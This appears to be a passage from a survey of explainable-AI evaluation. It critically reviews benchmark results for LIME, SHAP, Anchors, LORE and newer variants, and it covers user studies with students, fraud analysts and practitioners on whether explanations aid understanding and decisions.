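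Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, compared LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE on two tabular datasets. One, adult, is census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, german, contains the credit-risk data that appeared as credit-g in the SAFE benchmark. The black boxes were logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost. The average fidelity over 50 test cases was:

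| Dataset and black box | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.613 | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| adult, XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| adult, CatBoost | 0.960 | 0.777 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| german, logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.983 |
| german, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| german, CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.670 | 0.620 | 0.981 |

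Fidelity is above 90% only for LIME and LORE, although Bodria and colleagues write that it is for all methods. SHAP's low scores are probably misleading. SHAP does not produce a surrogate that predicts labels, so Bodria and colleagues trained an extra classifier on the sum of each case's SHAP values. By the efficiency axiom, that sum is the prediction minus the average prediction, so a single threshold on it should reproduce every label. A score of 0.613 therefore more likely reflects the extra classifier than the attributions.

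The high figures are also hard to compare across methods, because Bodria and colleagues define a surrogate's fidelity on the inputs used to train it, and each method generates its own training inputs. If the model gives the same label to 98% of the inputs in a neighbourhood, a surrogate that always gives that label has a fidelity of 98%. LORE's genetic algorithm is designed to include inputs with different labels, so a fidelity of 98% may be harder to achieve for LORE than for LIME.

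SHAP scored higher than LIME on faithfulness in five of the six comparisons. On the adult dataset, SHAP scored between 0.36 and 0.44 and LIME between 0.03 and 0.10. LIME scored higher only for logistic regression on the german dataset (0.23 against 0.19), where the scores varied too much between cases for the difference to be meaningful. The test may favour SHAP, since replacing a feature with a neutral value is close to how SHAP defines a contribution. Han and colleagues found that the choice of perturbation can decide the outcome of such comparisons.

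For stability, the average $L_x$ over 30 cases was:

| Dataset and black box | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 24.4 | 1.5 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| adult, XGBoost | 10.2 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| adult, CatBoost | 0.35 | 0.03 | 6.5 | 27.8 |
| german, logistic regression | 18.9 | 19.0 | 101 | 622 |
| german, XGBoost | 26.1 | 38.4 | 121 | 726 |
| german, CatBoost | 2.5 | 15.9 | 124 | 757 |

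SHAP was the most stable method on adult, while LIME was at least as stable on german. Bodria and colleagues conclude that no method is remarkably stable. That is fair, but $L_x$ also depends on units. Multiplying every attribution by 10 multiplies $L_x$ by 10 without changing what a reader learns. Rules must first be turned into vectors, and if those vectors contain thresholds, such as a loan of 3,000, the distances between them can run into the hundreds. The large values for LORE on german are therefore weak evidence that its rules are less stable than LIME's weights.

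The running times in seconds per explanation, which are rough, were:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE | DALEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.1–0.2 | 0.001–3 | 2–5 | 15–50 | 90–110 |
| german | 0.007–0.03 | 0.0008–0.002 | 2 | 2–6 | 0.8–2 |

Bodria and colleagues call SHAP the most efficient method, but they used model-specific algorithms to compute it for logistic regression and XGBoost. For CatBoost on the adult dataset they used Kernel SHAP, which took 3 seconds, while LIME took 0.2 seconds. That comparison is the relevant one for a team that needs a model-agnostic method, though the corresponding SHAP time on the german dataset is surprisingly short, at 0.002 seconds.

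### Stable explanations and local explanations

LIME draws new random samples each time it is run, so its explanation changes. Visani, who also developed GLEAMS, proposed two indices of LIME's stability with other researchers. Both are calculated from several LIME runs on the same case, each selecting $p$ features. The variables stability index (VSI) is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose that two runs select age, power and postcode, and a third selects age, power and make. The three pairs share 3, 2 and 2 of their three features, so the VSI is (1 + ⅔ + ⅔)/3, or 78%.

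The coefficients stability index (CSI) measures whether the coefficients also agree. It is the share of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over the features. A high VSI with a low CSI would mean that LIME reliably finds the same features but its estimates of how much they matter vary between runs. Because wide intervals overlap easily, a high CSI can mean either that the coefficients agree closely or that all of them are very uncertain.

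The easiest way to raise both indices is to widen the kernel. Because LIME draws its samples over a wide area, a narrow kernel gives few of them any weight. A standard measure of how many samples effectively contribute is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights. If the $M$ features of each sample are normally distributed around the case with standard deviation 1, and the weights are $\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\nu^2)$, the share that contributes is about

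$$\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\nu^2)^2}\right)^{M/2}.$$

For ten features and LIME's default of 5,000 samples, this gives:

| Kernel width $\nu$ | Standard deviation of each feature after weighting | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1,190 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 4,080 |

At a width of 0.5, the surrogate has to fit ten coefficients and an intercept to about 30 samples, so reruns will differ a lot. But a wide neighbourhood can produce a stable explanation that misdescribes the model's local behaviour. For the earlier example $f(x)=x^3-6x$, whose slope at $x=1$ is −3, every rerun with many widely spread samples would give a slope of almost exactly +9. Both indices would be excellent, even though the explanation would have the wrong sign for small changes around $x=1$.

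OptiLIME, also from Visani's group, searches for a kernel width that balances fidelity and stability for each case. GLIME and LEMON, two other variants of LIME, avoid part of the conflict between the two by drawing all the samples from a narrow distribution. All 5,000 samples then contribute at any width.

### Neural decision trees as surrogates

A more flexible surrogate can raise fidelity without making the neighbourhood smaller. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace LIME's linear model with a decision tree that has soft splits. Their method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to the neighbourhood, then rewrites it as a small neural network with the same splits. Where an ordinary split on feature $j$ at threshold $\alpha$ outputs −1 or 1, the network outputs $\tanh(\gamma(x_j-\alpha))$, which changes gradually between those values.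 Because this function is smooth, gradient-based training can adjust all the splits and leaf values together.

They tested it on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box, against LIME with a linear surrogate and LIME with an ordinary tree. Regularity used the two nearest neighbours of each case. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Surrogate | Fidelity (R²) | Stability across reruns | Regularity |
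|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.51 | 0.994 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary tree | 0.60 | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.84 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets and than the linear surrogate on seven. The largest gain over the linear surrogate was on California house prices, where R² rose from 0.30 to 0.96. Most of that gain came from using a tree, since the ordinary tree reached 0.89. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the linear surrogate reached 0.87 and the neural tree 0.71.

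Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared NDT-LIME with ten other variants of LIME. NDT-LIME had the highest fidelity on six datasets but the lowest on the Ames data. GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate and changes only the sampling, had the highest fidelity there, at 0.91. So neither a flexible surrogate nor better sampling is always the more effective change.

DLIME, which trains on a fixed cluster of real cases instead of random samples, had a rerun stability of exactly 1 on every dataset because it has no randomness. It also had the lowest fidelity of the eleven methods on the California data (0.26) and the lowest regularity on a dataset of handwritten digits (0.51). Neighbouring cases can belong to different clusters, which may explain why their explanations differ.

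The neural tree was less stable across reruns than the linear surrogate on every dataset. The difference was small except on the digits data, where the tree's stability was 0.816, equivalent to an angle of about 35 degrees between two explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation is acceptable and can even help, because one of the runs may produce a more faithful explanation. That holds only for someone who runs the method several times and keeps the explanation with the highest fidelity on new samples, not for a customer who receives a single explanation.

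Their fidelity figures are also for the soft tree, which is harder to read than an ordinary one. They set $\gamma=1$, so a split outputs 0.46 for an input 0.5 above its threshold, whereas a hard split would output 1. The prediction then mixes several leaves. A rule read from the path to a single leaf only approximates the surrogate, and its own fidelity could be considerably lower than 0.75.

### HF-LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

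Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, changed both the surrogate and the sampler. Their method, HF-LIME, uses a sum of hinge functions as the surrogate, a technique known as multivariate adaptive regression splines. A hinge such as $\max(0,x-t)$ is zero up to the knot $t$ and rises in a straight line after it, so a sum of hinges can follow a curve with straight pieces. For example, $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ equals $|x|$, which no single line can do. The sampler, taken from LEMON, picks a random direction and then a random distance from the case, up to a chosen radius.

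Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five datasets, three types of black box (naive Bayes, random forests and neural networks) and six kernel widths. They measured RMSE on 50,000 new samples around each case. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. HF-LIME's error was lower than LEMON's in 83 of the 90 combinations of dataset, black box and width, equal to three decimals in 5 and higher in 2.

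LEMON uses the same sampler as HF-LIME but with a linear surrogate, so comparing both with LIME separates the effect of the sampler from that of the hinges. The sampler alone reduced LIME's error by 47%, and the hinges reduced the remaining error by about a third. The 47% probably overstates the sampler's benefit, because the test samples came from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME were trained on, whereas LIME was trained on a different one.

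For naive Bayes on a wine dataset with 13 features, the errors were:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.652 | 0.303 | 0.245 |
| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.226 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, where all three methods are scored on the same inputs, because small neighbourhoods are easier to fit, as the parabola showed. HF-LIME has a lower error than LIME in every row, but comparing LIME at a width of 0.1 with HF-LIME at a width of 1 would make LIME look about 20 times as accurate.

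In the last two rows, LIME's surrogate has an RMSE above 0.5. A surrogate that always predicted ½ would do better, because the black box outputs probabilities and the error could never exceed 0.5. At a width of 4, most test samples are probably far from any real wine, and a line fitted to realistic data can predict probabilities well below 0 or above 1 there. LIME fails in this test, but few users need explanations for wines that could not exist.

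Large neighbourhoods can also be easy to approximate. For naive Bayes on data about liver patients, LIME's error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 but only 0.023 at a width of 4. LEMON and HF-LIME both reached 0.003 at the larger width. This is probably because naive Bayes gives nearly the same probability to almost every distant input, so a surrogate can be accurate while ignoring the features. R² would have shown this, since it compares the error with the variation in the predictions.

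Shrestha and colleagues also describe HF-LIME as more stable, because its RMSE varied less from case to case. Consistent error across cases is useful, but it differs from stability across reruns. A method could have the same error for every case and still select different features each time it ran.

### Rule-based explainers in the LUX study

Rules need different measures, because they predict labels and have no coefficients to compare. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) compared their method with LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN on 57 real datasets. LORE and EXPLAN each fit a decision tree to inputs generated around the case. LUX also fits a tree, but mostly to real cases. It selects nearby cases from each class, adds dense clusters of data that overlap with them, and generates extra inputs only where the black box is uncertain. To choose a split, it takes the usual measure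 of how well the split separates the classes and multiplies it by the feature's average SHAP importance.

Their measures included:

- fidelity, as the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) against the black box's labels
- simplicity, as the number of different features in a rule, where fewer is better
- stability, as the overlap between the sets of features $A$ and $B$ in two runs on the same case, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$
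- representativeness, as the share of branches in the tree that contain real cases

The fidelity and simplicity tests used the real datasets, and the stability and representativeness tests used artificial ones. They then ranked the methods on each dataset, with 4 for the best, or 3 for representativeness, where Anchors has no tree to test. The average ranks were:

| Property | LUX | LORE | EXPLAN | Anchors |
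|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 3.40 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 1.58 |
| Simplicity | 3.53 | 1.57 | 2.10 | 2.84 |
| Stability | 3.31 | 2.50 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| Representativeness | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 | – |

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. The average F1 score was about 0.83 for LUX, 0.80 for both LORE and EXPLAN, and 0.69 for Anchors. On four software-defect datasets, LORE and EXPLAN both have a fidelity of exactly 0.80 with no variation between cases. Real measurements are unlikely to produce this, so LUX's wins on those datasets should count for little. Anchors scored lower partly because Bobek and Nalepa gave a score of 0 whenever a method produced no explanation. Giving no explanation is a weakness, but a team may prefer a method that sometimes gives no rule to one that gives a wrong rule.

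LUX's advantage in representativeness is much clearer. Bobek and Nalepa call a branch without real cases a phantom branch. A car insurer's tree might have one for 19-year-olds with 15 years of driving experience, and a counterfactual rule from that branch would require changes that no customer could make. With 4 features, phantom branches made up 4% of LUX's trees, 10% of LORE's and 15% of EXPLAN's. With 36 features, the figures were 0%, 32% and 15%. LUX does well largely by construction, because it hardly uses artificial inputs, but this also leaves it with little information about how the black box treats unusual cases.

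The methods differed most in stability when there were many features. With 49 features, the overlap between two runs was 0.93 for LUX, 0.42 for Anchors, 0.40 for LORE and 0.15 for EXPLAN. With 4 features, LUX had an overlap of 0.79, below Anchors at 1.00 and LORE at 0.84.

The simplicity score favours LUX when a rule combines two features in one condition, as in "$x_2<x_1+12.36$ and $x_2\ge7.92$". The score counts two features here, the same as for "$x_1<3$ and $x_2\ge7.92$", but most people would find the first rule harder to read. Bobek and Nalepa acknowledge that such rules are hard to understand as text, and LUX draws them as scatterplots. They also name the amount of computation as a major limitation, since every explanation requires SHAP values, a neighbourhood search and clustering.

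### An audit score that did not discriminate

A single score for trustworthiness would be convenient for regulators and managers. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose one that averages robustness and fidelity. Robustness is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the scaled attributions before and after adding small random noise to the input. Fidelity comes from a removal test:

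$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They average $F_k$ over several values of $k$.

They applied the score to SHAP and LIME explanations of models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset had only 253 records. The removal test gave:

| Black box and method | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
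|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, Ralinirina and colleagues found that the score stayed near 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82, and that it was almost the same for SHAP and LIME. They attribute this to overconfidence. If a model's predictions are always close to 0 or 1, they argue, removing any set of features changes them by roughly the same fraction. Another possible explanation is that the model relies on only one or two features, which both SHAP and LIME rank near the top. Removing those would change the prediction by 38%, and removing the rest would have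 no further effect. In that case, the flat score would indicate that both rankings are good.

Removing three features at random would help decide between these explanations. If the prediction still changed by 38%, the rankings would be no better than chance, whereas hardly any change would mean that both methods had found the features that matter. A removal test should always include such a control. Removing 82 of the 83 features adds little, because the removed features are then almost the same under any two rankings.

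The score is also reversed. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the removed features matter, but by their formula it means the prediction barely changed. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6%, and removing SHAP's changed it by 16%. SHAP had found more influential features, but LIME received the higher combined trust score (0.812 against 0.729). A method that always named the same ten features, none of which the model used, would get perfect scores for robustness and for removing up to ten features.

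Robustness had a related problem because Tree SHAP returned zero for every feature in some XGBoost cases, which left the divergence undefined. Adding a tiny constant to each attribution before scaling turns such an explanation into equal shares for all 83 features. If the attributions are still all zero after the noise is added, the two explanations match and robustness is 1. These all-zero explanations may have contributed to the robustness of XGBoost with SHAP, which was the highest of all the combinations at 0.978. Ralinirina and colleagues read them as a sign that the model was already certain of its answer. By the efficiency axiom, however, all-zero attributions mean that the explained output equals its average, which doesn't show that the model was certain.

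Even a well-designed audit has to assume some good faith, because an explanation with high measured fidelity can still mislead if the model's owner wants it to. When the owner cooperates, auditors learn more from separate robustness and fidelity scores than from their average. An average of 0.8 could come from a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.6, or from a robustness of 0.6 and a fidelity of 1. A loan applicant would have reason to prefer the explanation with higher fidelity if that score were sound.

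## Studies with users and practitioners

An explanation can have high fidelity and perfect stability and still mean nothing to the loan applicant who receives it. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation is understood, helps them predict the black box's output, and improves their decisions. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* sorts the usual measures into task performance, trust calibration (knowing when to trust the model), and self-reported understanding and trust. Self-reports are the easiest to collect, but they often don't match performance.

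### Predicting the black box's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding by asking 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of black-box neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted high or low income from the Adult census data.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the network's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

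Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a prototype method, which shows a similar known case, a decision-boundary method, which shows small edits that reverse the prediction, and a composite of all four. Before seeing explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census data. The following table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% margins, and the students' ratings of the explanations from 1 to 7:

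| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, census data | Rating, reviews | Rating, census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Only LIME on census data had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.014). With ten comparisons, at least one result this extreme would occur about 13% of the time even if no explanation had any effect. The 6-point gap between LIME and Anchors is also too small to distinguish them, given a margin of error of about 12 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032), and no other effect was significant.

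The students answered the same questions twice, so practice could account for some of the gains. But practice should have helped every group, and on the census data the composite group hardly improved.

That group also gave its explanations the second-highest rating. Hase and Bansal checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly in the counterfactual test. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census data was almost the same. A weak link is possible, but ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped.

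One failure shows why a correct explanation may not help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated an altered version beginning "A teary film" as negative. According to the Anchors explanation, the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive prediction. That rule didn't apply once the word was removed, so it gave students no basis for predicting the new rating. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each and a baseline of 0.91, which wrongly suggested that changing the wording would matter little. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after students saw explanations.

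People extract less information from explanations than a program can. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a program trained on 16 examples predicted the black box's output correctly 94% of the time with LIME explanations, compared with 82% for students. LIME, Anchors and no explanation ranked in the same order by accuracy for the program and the students.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether more correct explanations improve understanding. Its 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI on artificial time series, using attributions that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Not every reduction in correctness measurably reduced understanding. When understanding did fall, fewer participants predicted accurately, rather than everyone's accuracy falling evenly. Even with fully correct attributions, only some participants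 predicted well above chance. A small advantage in a fidelity benchmark may therefore not improve users' understanding, at least for attributions on unfamiliar data.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) instead tested explanations on a real decision. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed card payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model, a variant of a random forest, to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally the score with the six largest attributions from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter (the Tree Interpreter of the previous experiments). Of the three, only LIME fits a surrogate and works on any model.

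| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With Tree SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. However, none of the differences between the explanations and the score alone was significant, even at the lenient 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used. The analysts were slower with LIME than with TreeInterpreter, and they were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster. LIME's explanations varied little, drawing on only 34 of the 111 available features, and the most common feature appeared in 90% of the explanations. *A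 Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) later compared the methods on the same task and found that LIME's features matched those that analysts consider important slightly less well than the other two methods' features did.

Jesus and colleagues had raised the share of fraud in the sample to 50% and counted every error equally, although approving a purchase on a stolen card usually costs more than blocking an honest customer. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They used the same analysts, the actual fraud rate of 15% and 500 transactions per condition, and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo conditions, in which the explanations used either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the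 seconds in the time of purchase.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, and $v_i$ for the value of transaction $i$, it is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\sum_{\text{blocked honest}}v_i+3\sum_{\text{approved fraud}}v_i}{4\sum_{\text{all honest}}v_i}.$$

An honest purchase counts four times its value because the customer may return.

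| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision | Analyst "sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 33% |
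| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | – |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | – |

This time the score raised accuracy, and explanations did not raise it further. Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly, and real explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts with LIME were the most confident and the most accurate. They also lost the most revenue, but the differences in revenue were not significant.

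Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every transaction would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, it would lose 3 × 15 / (4 × 85), or 13% of revenue, a worse result than in any condition in the table.

The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor. They were about as confident with the placebos as with the score alone, and rated the quality of the information much lower. But neither their doubts about the placebos nor their greater confidence in the real explanations changed how often they escalated a case.

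These results don't prove that explanations are useless for this task. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop in the share of fraud caught, from 49% to 38%, has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with Tree SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Three analysts are also too few to represent fraud analysts in general, however many transactions they review.

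### Satisfaction and trust in recent studies

Other experiments have also found a gap between what people like and what helps them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Only the actionable explanations improved performance, but people were equally satisfied with the AI system in both cases. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants worked with predictions about business processes and found rule-based explanations the most satisfying and the easiest to understand. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change the prediction, improved task performance but satisfied people less.

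Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without text written by a large language model. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, with the largest gains among people who had seen the fewest such charts. Fluent text may well help beginners read a chart, but it could also make them overconfident, and these ratings can't distinguish the two effects.

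Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used trust and satisfaction to choose a method for a supply-chain department at Bosch in Portugal. A random forest predicted demand for car electronics components. Five members of staff, mainly data scientists, and five outside researchers rated eight kinds of chart, including one from LIME and four from SHAP. For each question on a five-point scale, the system calculates

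$$T=\frac{(\text{trust after}-\text{trust before})+4}{8},\qquad S=\frac{\text{satisfaction}-1}{4},$$

and then combines the averages of $T$ and $S$, giving experienced users more weight.

The staff preferred SHAP's waterfall chart, which shows how each feature moves one prediction up or down from the average. The researchers preferred SHAP's decision plot, followed by LIME. Trust hardly rose with any chart. Reis and colleagues point out that satisfaction scored higher than trust, but the two scales aren't comparable. On the trust scale, 0.5 means no change, and someone whose trust was already 4 out of 5 can't score above 0.625.

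The decision plot was among the researchers' favourites but in the staff's bottom three for satisfaction, although it displays the same Shapley values as the waterfall chart. The ratings therefore reflect the design of the charts as well as the methods behind them. One of the five staff members also determined a third of the score, with a weight of 0.5, while the other four, who had up to three years of experience, had a weight of 0.25 each. Reis and colleagues say that this person's positive ratings raised the waterfall chart's score, and acknowledge that their sample was small.

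The main problem is that nobody measured the staff's decisions, and a larger sample would not solve it. The forest predicted demand well, so more trust in it would have been reasonable. But with a bad model, the same formula would give the highest score to whichever explanation persuaded people to trust the model most.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

People who apply several explanation methods to one prediction often have to choose between conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs, and ignored the sizes of the attributions, which they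 thought could not be compared between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features for an insurance customer are age (+), power (+) and postcode (−), while another's are power (+), age (+) and postcode (+). The measures give:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
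| Rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | ⅔ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | ⅔ |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning: A Practitioner's Perspective" compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tabular data, news sentences and images. On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95.

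Agreement between two explanations' top features depends on how many features the dataset has. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on a criminal-justice dataset with only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. In the fraud study of Jesus and colleagues, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 24% of their top six features, well above the 5% expected by chance with 111 features.

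Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions, as gradients and gradient × input do. A practitioner should therefore first decide which question matters.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 academics and industry practitioners. When participants saw a disagreement between the two, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was an option, and gradient × input only 7%. They justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date in 33% of cases, by its fit with their intuition in 32%, and by saying that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%.

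Judging explanations by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find a model's mistakes. In the newsgroup example, the classifier relied on the word "Posting", and someone who preferred the more plausible explanation would have missed the fault.

Fourteen participants said that they also encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation, and five described no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups into a figure of 86%, or 12 people.

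### Which criteria matter for which purpose

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which properties an explanation should have for different purposes. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience, who rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The experts' average ratings for six of the criteria were:

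| Criterion | Improving a model | Assessing its capability | Supporting a decision | Learning about a field | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Stable for similar cases | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
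| States its own limits | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Shows the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 3.83 | 4.00 |

The importance of completeness varied most with the purpose of the explanation. It ranked among the top three of 12 criteria for auditing but last for supporting a decision, where people usually need to understand only one prediction. Faithfulness was important for every purpose, although one expert would accept omissions in an explanation for newcomers. The type of application, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, made no significant difference for the experts.

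The crowd workers mostly agreed with the experts, but they gave more weight to explanations tailored to their own needs. For assessing a model's capability, they rated tailoring 4.28, tied for first with ease of understanding, while the experts rated tailoring 3.63.

Both groups wanted explanations to show their own limits and the model's uncertainty. A LIME bar chart of word weights shows neither, though the LIME software could easily display the surrogate's local R² as a warning. An Anchors rule shows its limits better because it comes with its precision and coverage.

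Liao and colleagues collected opinions about imagined tasks and warn against relying on their exact figures. People may also overestimate how well they can recognise the properties they ask for in explanations. The fraud analysts, for example, were more confident when given explanations that brought no measurable benefit.

### Speed and feature generation

The survey of Liao and colleagues left out model-agnosticism, computing time and feature generation. They built their list partly from the usability section of Sokol and Flach's fact sheets and excluded the requirements meant for developers. Other user studies provide little evidence on these criteria either. The fraud experiments timed the analysts' decisions but did not vary how long the analysts waited for an explanation. Reis and colleagues dropped a question about speed because the participants, who rated charts prepared in advance,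 weren't interested in it.

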